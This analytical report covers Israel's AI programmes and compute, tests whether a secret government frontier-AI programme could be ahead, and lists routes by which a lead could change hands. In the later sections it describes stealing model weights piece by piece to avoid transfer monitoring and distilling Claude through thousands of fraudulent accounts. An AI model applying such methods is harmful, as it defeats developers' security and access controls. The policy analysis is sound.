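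Israel Aerospace Industries approved an AI division in November. The division will bring AI into engineering, production and resource management, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Концерн IAI создает специальное подразделение по искусственному интеллекту* (2026). Any large manufacturer might use AI in these ways.

Contracts are more informative than names because they show what the buyer gets. The Jerusalem Post's *Jeen Defense wins 14.9m NIS defense AI contract* describes a Defence Ministry order from August 2026. Jeen's platform lets large organisations run generative AI offline, and the ministry is paying for software development, adaptation, installation and maintenance. Jeen's chief executive hopes to build an Israeli equivalent of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software and does not train frontier models.

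The ministry's order from Jeen is worth about $5 million at three shekels to the dollar. That would buy roughly 140 chips at the price of the hardware in xAI's Colossus. The whole agreement could reach 45 million shekels over two years, enough for about 430 chips. The order was Jeen's largest from the ministry, but other suppliers may have larger, unannounced ones.

### The civilian plan for a national model

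Askal, who is in charge of the plan for a national model, used to command Unit 9900, which analyses satellite images and maps. Many of his directorate's staff came from the Defence Ministry. But much of the directorate's programme concerns schools, hospitals and traffic.

On 16 June 2026 the government approved a national programme with a goal of 100,000 AI processors, according to Israel National News. It also promised to focus on AI for cyber security and "physical AI", which controls machines. Benjamin Netanyahu, the prime minister, launched the programme in August and said it would make Israel a "global superpower" in AI (The Jerusalem Post, *Benjamin Netanyahu introduces National AI Program, seeks to make Israel global superpower*). In November Askal presented a longer list of targets, including two gigawatts of power and a "sovereign" foundation model, according to Arutz 7's *ישראל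 נערכת לעידן חדש* (2026). OpenAI alone was using about two gigawatts at the end of 2025.

The directorate's budget is much smaller than its targets would require. Globes reports that the directorate had 3 billion shekels (about $1 billion) for 2026 and a staff of 20. Globes puts the price of 100,000 of Nvidia's new Rubin processors at $13.5 billion, more than 13 times that budget. Officials were reportedly willing to settle for 3,000 to 6,000 more processors for government and universities and to encourage private companies to buy the rest. The Finance Ministry had already cut an expected increase in the budget. In August the directorate had published a call for proposals for the national model but did not know whether an Israeli or a foreign company would build it.

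Israeli governments have announced such plans before, and Globes counts this one as the fourth in seven years. An adviser's plan in 2020 called for 5 billion shekels and got about 1 billion. Officials shelved an earlier project for a Hebrew language model after ChatGPT came out, when millions of shekels had already been spent on it. In 2025 a committee under Jacob Nagel, a former head of the National Security Council, proposed spending 25 billion shekels over five years. Globes' *Draft national AI plan calls for spending NIS 25b* reports that the Finance Ministry had done no work on where that money would come from.

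The Jerusalem Post's *Israel attempts to catch up in AI* gives three reasons why Israel fell behind: it has little land for data centres, few natural resources to power them, and a government that is slow to invest in new projects. The government's slowness mattered less in cyber security, where private companies led and the state followed, but large AI projects need heavy public investment.

Official audits support the point about slow investment. Israel's State Comptroller found that the government had committed only about 30 million of the 270 million shekels it had approved for the first phase of a supercomputer. The Comptroller's *National preparedness in the field of artificial intelligence* (2024) adds that Israel had slipped in three international rankings since 2019 and that nobody was in overall charge of a national plan. The directorate has since taken on that role, at least on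 paper.

Electricity is still a problem. In July 2026 the regulator stopped issuing licences for new data centres, and it had not resumed by the end of November, according to Globes' *Nvidia to fuel massive AI infrastructure expansion in Israel* (2026). The government has considered putting its next supercomputer in another country because building there would be quicker, even though the machine is meant to make Israel independent.

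The plan could succeed even if the national model is not a frontier model. A hospital that fears losing access to Claude needs a replacement that works well enough and that no foreign company can switch off. An adapted open-weight model could meet that need.

### Israel's public compute and one training run

Published figures for the national supercomputer range from 1,000 to 4,000 processors because some count the whole data centre and others only the chips the state programme will allocate. Nebius (2025), the Dutch cloud company that built and runs it, says its Israeli data centre has 4,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. The state programme will allocate 1,000 B200s at reduced prices over the coming years, 70% to companies and 30% to researchers, according to Israel Innovation Authority's *Access to National Supercomputer is Open* (2026). The state contributed 160 million shekels to a project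 costing more than 500 million, according to Israel Innovation Authority's *Nebius selected to establish Israel's national supercomputer* (2025).

If each B200 counts as 2.3 H100s, the 4,000 chips equal about 9,200 H100s. The Innovation Authority's figure of 16,000 petaflops equals about 8,000 H100s if it refers to 8-bit arithmetic.

Globes estimates that 200,000 new processors would be a twentyfold increase for Israel as a whole, which implies that the country now has about 10,000. The table treats all of these as B200s, which probably overstates Israel's computing power because some are likely to be older. As before, it assumes a 90-day run at 40% of top speed. The last column shows how long each group of chips would need for the example run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

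| Chips | H100-equivalents | 90-day run, in FLOP | Time for the example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| State allocation, 1,000 B200s | 2,300 | 7 × 10²⁴ | 11 years |
| All of Nebius's site, 4,000 B200s | 9,200 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 years |
| All AI processors in Israel, about 10,000 | 23,000 | 7 × 10²⁵ | 13 months |
| Half of OpenAI's chips, end of 2026 | 3.5 million | 1.1 × 10²⁸ | Under 3 days |

All the known AI processors in Israel, working together for three months, would not reach California's threshold. The state's share of them could not all work on one model anyway, because the programme divides it among many users. Companies can apply for as few as 16 chips, for one to six months at a time.

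These totals exclude any classified military machines, so an assessor has to estimate their possible size separately. But to match half of OpenAI's chips, those machines would need about 150 times the computing power of everything in the public count.

The figures for Israel's computing power will soon rise. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that four cloud companies would install more than 200,000 of its processors in Israel by 2030. These would equal 460,000 H100s if all were B200s, or 1.6 million if all were Rubins, each worth perhaps eight H100s. The higher total is slightly less than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

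The four companies receiving these chips will rent them out, so it would be a mistake to credit the chips to the Israeli state, let alone its army. Half are due to go to SDS, whose customers already include Google and Microsoft, and a model that Google trained near Tel Aviv would still belong to Google.

### The best case for Israel

The case for Israel starts with its people. The Israel Innovation Authority ranks the country at the top worldwide for the quality and density of its AI talent, but acknowledges a serious shortage of specialists. Unit 8200's project shows what the reserve system can do with that talent. In a war, the army can call up engineers who know how Google or Meta trains its models, which would be much harder for the Pentagon.

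Israel also has combat data and officers used to fielding new software quickly. The Jerusalem Post reports that the AI directorate's own review identified two main strengths, combining AI with cyber security and finding practical solutions to front-line problems. Small models suit this work. A model that has to run on a drone or an isolated military network can't be very large, and one trained on the right recordings can beat a much larger general-purpose model at its one task.

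Foreign companies' research centres are another strength. Nvidia develops networking processors in Israel at Mellanox, a company it bought, to connect the chips in large training clusters. The Israeli business had revenue of $21 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a Globes headline. Israeli engineers therefore help build the machines that train frontier models, but Nvidia's customers own the models.

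The best Israeli start-ups tend to end up with foreign owners too. In August, Globes described Decart as the latest hope for an Israeli model developer and reported that Anthropic was close to buying it. The directorate wants to bring 100 scientists back from abroad, and three had agreed by August.

These advantages support a lead in using AI and in building small models for particular military tasks. They could matter a great deal in cyber security. If Unit 8200 had a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview, its officers might get more out of it than almost anyone else. But the unit would need a supplier willing to sell to it, and Microsoft has already shown that a supplier can withdraw its services.

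In June, Askal said that the great powers were absorbed in an arms race over research, energy and models, and that Israel's strength lay in applying AI to real life. Netanyahu's phrase "global superpower" sounds more ambitious, but the directorate's budget and its interest in schools and traffic fit Askal's description better.

This view would need revising if one Israeli customer reserved a very large cluster for a single model. That could first happen in 2027, when SDS expects 30,240 Rubin processors. If each matches eight H100s, together they would match about 240,000 H100s, roughly the same as the Solstice machine planned for Argonne. Like Solstice, they could train a respectable general-purpose model but not the most capable one.

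## How to test whether a secret programme could be ahead

Classified spending in the United States, China and Israel could hide a *secret programme*, an undisclosed effort to build a frontier model. Nobody can prove that no such programme exists. But one ahead of Anthropic and OpenAI would need chips, electricity, money and skilled people, and an assessor can estimate how much of each it could gather before somebody noticed.

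### Three secrets that governments kept

Governments have been years ahead of everyone else before. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion (more than $30 billion at today's prices) and employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944. The US Army had to hide a whole industry, including uranium plants in Tennessee and reactors in Washington State. Most Americans learned of the project only when the government announced the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945.

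The Soviet Union knew much earlier. It learned the general outlines of the American programme, and many sensitive technical details, from people connected with it, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Other people noticed signs of the programme. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. A year later Harry Truman, then a senator investigating war spending, asked about an expensive site in Washington State, and the secretary of war persuaded him to drop the matter.

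Secrets in cryptography lasted much longer. At GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, James Ellis worked out in 1970 that two people could communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods in 1973 and 1974. American academics announced the same ideas, now called public-key cryptography, in 1976 and 1977. GCHQ kept its own work secret until 1997, with only a few mathematicians' ideas and some internal papers to hide.

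America's National Security Agency (NSA) kept a similar secret about *differential cryptanalysis*, a way of attacking a cipher by studying how small changes in the input alter the output. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique around 1990 and found that the US government's standard cipher, designed in the 1970s, resisted it surprisingly well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the cipher's designers at IBM, explained that this was because IBM's team had known of the attack by 1974. The team had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA, which also knew of it. The secret was again an idea that a small group could keep, and it lasted about 16 years.

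### An industry or an idea

Frontier AI looks more like the atomic bomb than like secret work on ciphers, because it needs resources on a huge scale. OpenAI's expected compute bill for 2026 is larger than the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that a US national project could assemble the equivalent of about 27 million Nvidia H100 chips, more than chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Nobody could collect that many in secret, because the cloud companies' other customers would notice they had no chips to rent.

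The argument for the cipher comparison is that a few people could discover a much more efficient training method and keep it secret, so their programme would need fewer chips. RAND counts this kind of knowledge among the most valuable assets in AI, and reports that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

That rate makes it possible to calculate how far ahead a secret programme's methods would have to be to make up for having fewer chips:

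head start in months = 8 × log₂(rival's chips ÷ hidden chips)

The table compares three hidden clusters with half of the 7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI probably has at the end of 2026.

| Hidden cluster, in H100-equivalents | OpenAI's advantage in chips | Head start needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 350 times | 68 months |
| 100,000 | 35 times | 41 months |
| 1 million | 3.5 times | 14 months |

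These figures are probably too high, because OpenAI is unlikely to use half its chips for one training run. If it used a tenth of its chips, every head start in the table would shrink by about 19 months. The hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would then need methods almost two years ahead of OpenAI's, and the cluster of a million would need no head start. However, a secret programme would need a longer head start to beat OpenAI than to match it, and the rate of improvement may have changed since 2023.

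There is reason to doubt that a secret programme could have a head start of two years or more. The NSA once held a much longer lead in cryptography, but few people outside government studied ciphers in the early 1970s, and even then IBM found the same attack. Thousands of well-paid researchers now look for better ways to train AI, and DeepSeek took only about four months to catch up with OpenAI's first reasoning models.

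That example may make secrets look shorter-lived than they are, because DeepSeek could see that OpenAI's approach worked. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the historian Michael Gordin on a related dispute among American officials after the Second World War over how much to publish about the atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the advanced technical details were the secrets that mattered, while his opponents thought that even the general outlines would save a rival time. If the opponents were right, a method that nobody had heard of could stay exclusive for longer than OpenAI's did.

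The comparison with ciphers is imperfect, however, because Cocks could check his method on paper, whereas AI researchers usually have to train large models to find out whether a method still works at full scale. A programme with a secret algorithm would therefore need fewer chips, but still a great many.

### The missing million chips

Chips are also the easiest thing to count. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) includes a ledger of the world's AI chips as part of its answer to how inspectors could enforce an international agreement on AI. The ledger uses Epoch AI's ownership data for the end of 2025, so it counts chips in H100-equivalents.

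| Owner | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Named companies outside China | 15.7 million |
| Chinese companies | 1.12 million |
| Everyone else | 3.36 million |
| Total | 20.2 million |

About 4.5 million chips have no named owner in these data. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of them, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. That figure is a judgement, not a calculation, so the true number could easily be half or double.

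Epoch AI gives good reasons to think that most of the chips in the "everyone else" row have ordinary owners. The row includes dozens of small cloud companies that specialise in AI. The largest, CoreWeave, had 850 megawatts of data centres and probably owned more chips than xAI. The row also includes companies that buy chips for their own use, research organisations such as the US national laboratories, and some national projects that governments support but companies mostly own.

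The missing million sets an upper limit. If the figure is right, nobody can have a hidden cluster of 3 million chips built from those missing from the ledger. The gap does not show that anyone has a hidden cluster, because it would also appear if thousands of small buyers each owned a few hundred chips, or if the estimates were slightly wrong. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated the "everyone else" category by about a million H100-equivalents, as much as the whole gap.

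A million chips in one place would be hard to overlook. According to Epoch AI, the only two known sites with that many are Colossus 2, with 1.48 million H100-equivalents, and OpenAI's Abilene site, with 1.02 million. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so a site like Abilene costs about $31 billion, roughly as much as the Manhattan Project.

The limit has two weaknesses. The ledger lists chips by owner, not user, so a secret programme could run on chips correctly listed under Amazon or Microsoft. The ledger is also a year old, and the market has grown quickly since. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, so chipmakers sold about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. If sales grew 2.5 times in 2026, the stock is now about 54 million. If 5% of it is still unaccounted for, the limit has risen to about 2.7 million.

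A single programme with all 2.7 million untraced chips would have more than a third as many as OpenAI. If its methods were also about three months ahead, it could get as much out of them as OpenAI gets from half of its chips. The ledger alone therefore cannot rule out a serious secret rival. Such a rival is unlikely, though, because one buyer would need nearly all of the untraced chips and would have to put them in buildings that nobody has noticed.

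Inspections would greatly lower the limit on how many chips a secret programme could hide. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the United States and China could together locate 98.5% of existing chips if they agreed to inspect each other. The remaining 1.5% of the 2025 stock would be about 300,000 chips. No such agreement exists, so outsiders have to allow for a larger number of missing chips.

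### How small a data centre outsiders can find

Large data centres are easier to find than small ones. The table is based on the judgements in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, and on Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about a kilowatt per chip.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | How easy to find |
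|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Easy |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Unclear |
| Under 100 | Under 0.1 megawatts | Difficult |

Satellite images reliably show data centres above about 10 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A data centre of that size needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. At about 1 megawatt, the equipment is much like that of a hospital or hotel, and at about 100 kilowatts it is no different from ordinary air conditioning.

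The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. Joshua Clymer wrote a program to find data centres in satellite images. It found every one above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed the four smaller ones, which used between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are too few to set a precise limit. Intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites, since they have better images and other sources.

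Smaller sites are also harder to find because there are more buildings like them. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, few enough for a determined team to check one by one. The estimate for those above 0.1 megawatts was 10,000 to 30,000.

The images can show that a site exists and roughly how much power it uses, but a site used to train a secret model looks much like one used to answer customers' questions. Epoch AI sometimes cannot tell who uses a data centre even when it knows its location, owner and number of chips.

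Public searches are also far from complete. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a range from 30% to 79%. Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first, mostly includes only those that opened in 2024 or later, and says it may have missed many sites below 100 megawatts. A site's absence from the database is therefore not a sign that somebody has concealed it.

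Deliberate secrecy makes all of this harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can fully rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. By the earlier calculation, a programme with a site that size would need methods two to three and a half years ahead of OpenAI's. The sites easiest to miss are far too small to produce the best model by themselves.

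However, a programme might use several sites together. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect improvements in *distributed training*, which spreads one training run over many places, to let separate data centres work as one. They therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searching for secret buildings. Tracking chips also makes sense for an assessor, because a programme that divides its chips among ten sites still has to buy all of them, and only a few companies make the most important parts.

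### People, suppliers and power companies

People are often the weakest point of a secret project. The National Academies call human sources the surest way to find hidden nuclear material, and note that even Iraq and North Korea had high-level defectors. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) similarly propose whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work to detect secret AI projects. They warn that the value of whistleblowers depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

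A secret is more likely to leak the more people know it. Suppose each person who knows has a 0.1% chance of revealing it in any year, independently of the others. A secret known to ten people then has about a 1% chance of leaking each year, and one known to 1,000 people has a 63% chance, rising to 95% over three years. The 0.1% is only an illustration, but the calculation shows why GCHQ could keep a secret for decades more easily than a programme with hundreds of engineers, builders and suppliers could.

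A leak may reach a foreign government but not the newspapers, as happened with the atomic bomb, so rival governments' behaviour is worth watching. If China's leaders learned that the US military had a model far better than any company's, they would probably stop limiting imports of Nvidia chips and start pooling the chips they had.

Flyorov's method of looking for missing scientists works less well for AI. Researchers at the leading companies already publish little about their best methods, so a person who stops publishing may just have joined OpenAI. A stronger sign would be dozens of specialists in large training runs leaving several companies at about the same time without taking other known jobs. Colleagues and recruiters would notice, since companies compete hard for these people.

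Suppliers keep records that outsiders sometimes see. Epoch AI's study of smuggling cites a Chinese company's $120 million order for about 2,400 chips, which was large enough that Nvidia sent staff to inspect the site, though it was a tiny fraction of what a frontier model needs. The study also cites reporting on Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia found equipment for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Comparing two records can reveal a gap like this, though the gap doesn't show where the other chips went or that anyone broke the law.

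Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect only about a quarter of chip smuggling, with a range from 10% to 80%. It bases this assumption partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

A data centre's power supply also leaves records. A large site usually needs a grid connection, and in many places its diesel backup generators require an air-quality permit. These permits can show how many generators the site has and how powerful they are. They are most useful in the United States, where local governments put many of them online. Other countries publish much less, so a missing permit there is only weak evidence that no data centre exists.

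### What finding no trace is worth

When a secret programme would probably have left a trace and people have looked for one, finding nothing makes the programme less likely, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is true only if nobody would expect to find evidence.

Suppose an assessor starts with a 10% probability that a leading secret programme exists, and thinks such a programme would have a 20% chance of leaving no public trace. Both numbers are illustrative. Out of 1,000 imaginary worlds, 100 have a programme, and in 20 of those nobody finds a trace. The other 900 have no programme and no trace. So 920 worlds have no trace, and a programme exists in 20 of them:

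20 ÷ (20 + 900) ≈ 2%

If the programme had a 60% chance of leaving no trace, the result would be 60 ÷ 960, or about 6%. The table adds a more suspicious assessor, who starts at 30%.

| Starting probability | After no trace, if 20% of programmes leave none | After no trace, if 60% leave none |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 6% |
| 30% | 8% | 20% |

Two people can therefore see the same lack of evidence and reasonably reach probabilities that differ by a factor of ten. They should argue about the starting probability and how well a programme could hide, since the arithmetic is not in dispute.

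Estimating one overall chance that a secret programme would leave no trace is safer than multiplying separate chances of hiding its chips, staff and power supply. Multiplying them is a common mistake. It treats the three as independent, but a government that can keep its purchases secret is probably good at keeping its staff quiet too. If an assessor gives the programme a 20% chance of hiding each one, multiplying gives a 0.8% chance of hiding all three, which would reduce a 10% starting probability to less than 0.1%.

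Another mistake, which people who believe in a secret leader often make, is to combine a small project's chance of staying hidden with a large project's chance of winning. Governments almost certainly have small secret AI projects, and most of those leave no public trace. But a small project cannot have the best model unless its methods are years ahead, and a project big enough to lead would be much harder to hide.

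A lack of reports is also weaker evidence where fewer people have looked. Most of the data centres in Epoch AI's database are in the United States, so an unreported site in western China would be less surprising than one in Ohio. Government agencies have presumably searched China thoroughly, but they may not publish what they find.

### The United States

The limit on missing chips is least useful for assessing the United States, because a secret American programme could use chips whose owner is publicly known. Any of the big cloud companies could rent a large cluster to a classified customer.

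The cost would not rule this out. OpenAI's $50 billion bill for 2026 works out at a little over $10 billion a year for each million H100-equivalents. That is about 1% of US defence spending and about a tenth of the published total for intelligence. But the cloud company would have to turn away other customers at a time when OpenAI and Anthropic want all the chips they can get. It would also have to report billions of dollars of revenue in its public accounts without saying where it came from, and analysts might ask about it.

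Finding staff would be a bigger problem for a secret programme. Most people who know how to train a frontier model work for a few companies, and no report has described a large group of them leaving for government work. The Pentagon also fought hard to keep Claude and then replaced it with other companies' models, which is evidence against a secret programme being ahead.

Reporters found out about one secret American AI project, even though it was specialised and far smaller than a frontier training run. *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program*, a news story republished by the Pentagon-sponsored information centre DSIAC, describes research on using AI to anticipate missile launches and track mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere. This is limited evidence that a larger secret programme would also be discovered, because nobody can count the projects that reporters never found.

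For the United States, a 60% chance that a secret programme would leave no trace is more plausible than 20%, because the classified budget is large and American companies own many chips. Finding no trace should therefore lower an assessor's estimate by less than half. The government also has less reason to build its own model if it can use the companies' models before release.

### China

A secret Chinese programme would have to draw on a much smaller supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. These could make up much of the missing million, so adding the two figures could count many chips twice. Even 1.6 million, the top of Epoch AI's range, would be fewer than OpenAI was using at the time.

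The smuggled chips also seem to be widely scattered. Sellers in China's grey market told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and one described an order for 2,000. In a larger scheme, American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of equipment, which Epoch AI estimates is equivalent to about 141,000 H100s. That would be enough for a large cluster if it had all reached one buyer, but the prosecutors say the servers went to China through a network of brokers.

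Outsiders can find large sites in China even without local permit records, as Epoch AI did with Huawei's Horinger data centre. A secret site would have to be several times larger than Horinger to have a chance of producing the best model, and American intelligence agencies have strong reasons to look for such a site.

If Beijing had taken a large share of the country's chips for a secret project, companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek would have fewer, and their models would improve more slowly. Chinese models fell further behind in late 2026, but an ordinary chip shortage would have the same effect, so this is very weak evidence of a secret project. Reports that the state was requisitioning chips from these companies would be much stronger evidence.

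China's government controls its press and can keep officials quiet, so a secret programme there would have a better chance of leaving no public trace than the 20% in the example. It would still have to hide from foreign intelligence, and it would have fewer chips than an American programme. The chip shortage is a stronger reason than the lack of public evidence to doubt that a secret Chinese programme is ahead.

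### Israel

Israel has kept a very large secret before. It has never officially acknowledged having nuclear weapons, and this history is a fair reason to take the idea of a secret Israeli AI programme more seriously than the country's size would suggest. But official silence did not keep the nuclear site at Dimona hidden. American spy planes photographed it during construction, and American newspapers were writing about it by the end of 1960, long before the technician Mordechai Vanunu told a British newspaper in 1986 what he had seen there.

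A large AI programme would be even harder to hide in Israel. The known AI processors there equal about 23,000 H100s at most. A cluster equal to a million H100s would need more than 40 times as many, and Israel would have to import all of them from a few foreign suppliers. The cluster would also need about as much power as the Abilene site, in a small country whose regulator stopped licensing new data centres in July. Renting chips abroad would avoid the power shortage, but the foreign cloud company would know about the project and could withdraw its services, as Microsoft did with some of those it provided to the Israeli Defence Ministry.

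Hundreds of engineers would also have to keep the secret, and many of them would be reservists who return to jobs at Google, Meta or Nvidia. Reporters learned about Unit 8200's Arabic model, which was a much smaller project. 20% is therefore a generous estimate of the chance that an Israeli programme large enough to lead would leave no trace. A cluster of a few thousand chips on a military base could easily go unnoticed, however, and would be enough to adapt an open-weight model for intelligence work.

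## How a lead could change hands

Getting hold of a finished model takes far fewer chips and people than building one, so the developer that builds the most capable AI first may not be the only one to have it for long. A government that could never have trained the model might end up controlling it.

The table gives a rough estimate for each way the lead could change hands. Chinese developers are probably seven to ten months behind the leading American ones, counting unreleased models, so the American lead over China is the one most at risk.

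| Route | What changes | Lead it could erase |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | The thief becomes a second holder | All seven to ten months, at once |
| Distillation | The follower becomes a better builder | Unknown, at most about a year |
| Open release | Anyone with enough chips becomes a holder | All but about six weeks, if the leader published its best model |
| Hiring staff | The follower becomes a better builder | Up to about five months, over a year |
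| Early government access | The government becomes the first user | None between builders |
| Government takeover | The state becomes the holder | None by itself |

### Stealing the weights

A thief could run one copy of a stolen model on hardware that costs far less than a training cluster. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in 2025, assumes that the weights of a leading model fill about 3 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so about 40 of them could hold one copy. At the price of the hardware in xAI's Colossus, those 40 chips would cost $1.4 million. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier training example costs about $3.5 billion. A thief who wanted thousands of copies working at once would need many more chips.

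In the scenario, Chinese spies use an insider's credentials to break into about 25 servers and copy roughly 4% of the weights from each. Each 100-gigabyte piece takes under two minutes to send out at a gigabyte per second, and the active part of the operation takes less than two hours. A company that watched only for a single large transfer could miss the theft.

Security specialists often use RAND's five-level scale to describe how well a developer protects its model weights. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, but only levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop attacks by states. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a review by the AI Futures Project, expresses doubt that Anthropic and OpenAI have reached even level 3, because neither is yet secure against current AI agents. It adds that they may protect their weights better than their general security suggests.

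For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists, including researchers at leading developers and former intelligence officers. They concluded that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer. In an earlier investigation, insiders had told them that foreign states regularly stole model weights. One former OpenAI researcher guessed that the company tolerates the risk because better security would slow it down and the government would do little to punish a leak.

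Three publicly known incidents involved Chinese hackers or companies, but none is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. A Chinese hacking group sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees, a former Google engineer took AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, and state-backed Chinese hackers obtained a Microsoft key that opened customers' data on its cloud servers.

There is also some evidence that Chinese companies do not have the weights. If they did, their models would probably not be months behind, and they would have had little reason to collect Claude's answers through thousands of false accounts, as Anthropic says they did. The Chinese state could still have copies that it keeps for its intelligence agencies.

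Stealing the leading model would erase the whole lead immediately, but the lead would start to grow again unless the thief could improve the model as fast as its builder. A thief that progressed two-thirds as fast would be four months behind after one year and eight months behind after two, about as far behind as China is now. Stealing training methods and code is less spectacular, but it is easier to do unnoticed and improves the thief's own ability to build models.

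Stealing a model cannot by itself put the thief ahead, because the victim still has it, but a thief who also sabotages the victim's work could take the lead. National security professionals told Harris and Harris that China might copy a model close to superintelligence, disrupt the American developer's work, and give the copy to Chinese companies to finish.

### Learning from another model's answers

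Distillation lets a follower learn from a stronger model without breaking in to steal its weights. The follower sends the model a large number of questions and saves the answers, often with the working. It can discard wrong answers where a program can check them, and then trains its own model to produce the remaining answers. This gives the follower millions of worked examples that would otherwise take experts or a great deal of trial and error to produce.

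Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic objects to unauthorised distillation. It says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, breaking its terms of service and its ban on use in China.

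OpenAI made a similar accusation that month, telling a House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security, a law and policy site. None of the three companies Anthropic named had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the line between illicit copying and standard industry practice is hard to draw.

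The training would have taken little compute. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on that text once would take about 2 × 10²² FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the compute for the 100,000-chip run. Distillation has also sometimes needed far fewer than 16 million examples.

But the number of exchanges does not show how much the Chinese models improved as a result. Some of the accounts may have been used to test Claude as a competing product or for ordinary programming, and outsiders cannot inspect the companies' training data.

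China lags by about eighteen months in compute but only five to nine months in models, which suggests that distillation explains at most the difference of nine to thirteen months. Rented chips and China's own training methods must explain some of that difference, and a fair guess is that distillation explains less than half.

American companies have since made their models harder to copy, and Washington restricted rented chips in November. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be difficult to tell which change was responsible. Anthropic also combines the two in its scenarios for 2028. In the optimistic scenario, the United States limits both China's access to chips and its use of distillation, while in the pessimistic one it does neither and China catches up.

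A follower can distil only a model it can query. A leader that kept its best model for its own staff would prevent followers from distilling it, but would also lose the revenue from selling it.

### Publishing weights and hiring people

A developer that publishes a model's weights lets anyone with enough chips run the model, and it cannot take the weights back. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the weights of their best models. If either did, its followers would be behind only by the progress in models still unreleased, which would be about six weeks' worth if the delay before Claude Mythos Preview's announcement is typical.

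For now, open release matters most to the actors furthest behind. An army with no model of its own could download a good Chinese one and be within about a year of the frontier without training anything.

The US government has not closed this route. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House's framework for frontier models does not restrict open models after their release, and that officials were negotiating separately over the use of Chinese models in the United States.

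Employees who move to a rival take methods with them, but not model weights. Meta's recruitment from its rivals gives a rough idea of how much hiring can help. It helped Meta halve its gap to the best model in about a year, a gain of roughly six ECI points, which equals about five months of progress. Meta also had plenty of chips, so hiring explains only part of that gain.

The movement of researchers between countries is more sensitive. Harris and Harris say that Chinese nationals make up a large fraction of the researchers at leading American developers, and warn that Beijing can put pressure on people with family or money in China. Excluding these researchers would reduce the risk of spying but also weaken those developers. Some of the excluded researchers would probably go to work for Chinese developers, taking with them the knowledge the exclusion was meant to protect.

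### What the US government can order

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make a company fill government orders for national defence before its other customers' orders. The Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026. It is much less clear whether the Act could force a company to sell a version of a product it does not offer, or to hand over its model weights.

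Under the executive order on classification, the US government can classify only information that it owns or controls, or that somebody produced for it. It normally could not classify a model that a company trained with its own money. The Atomic Energy Act makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, but extending that rule to AI would take an act of Congress.

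In practice the US government used export law. On 12 June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 went on sale, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees working in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic said it could not block only foreign nationals at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

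Two weeks later the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and some "trusted partners" from the rule on Mythos 5. It lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, according to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

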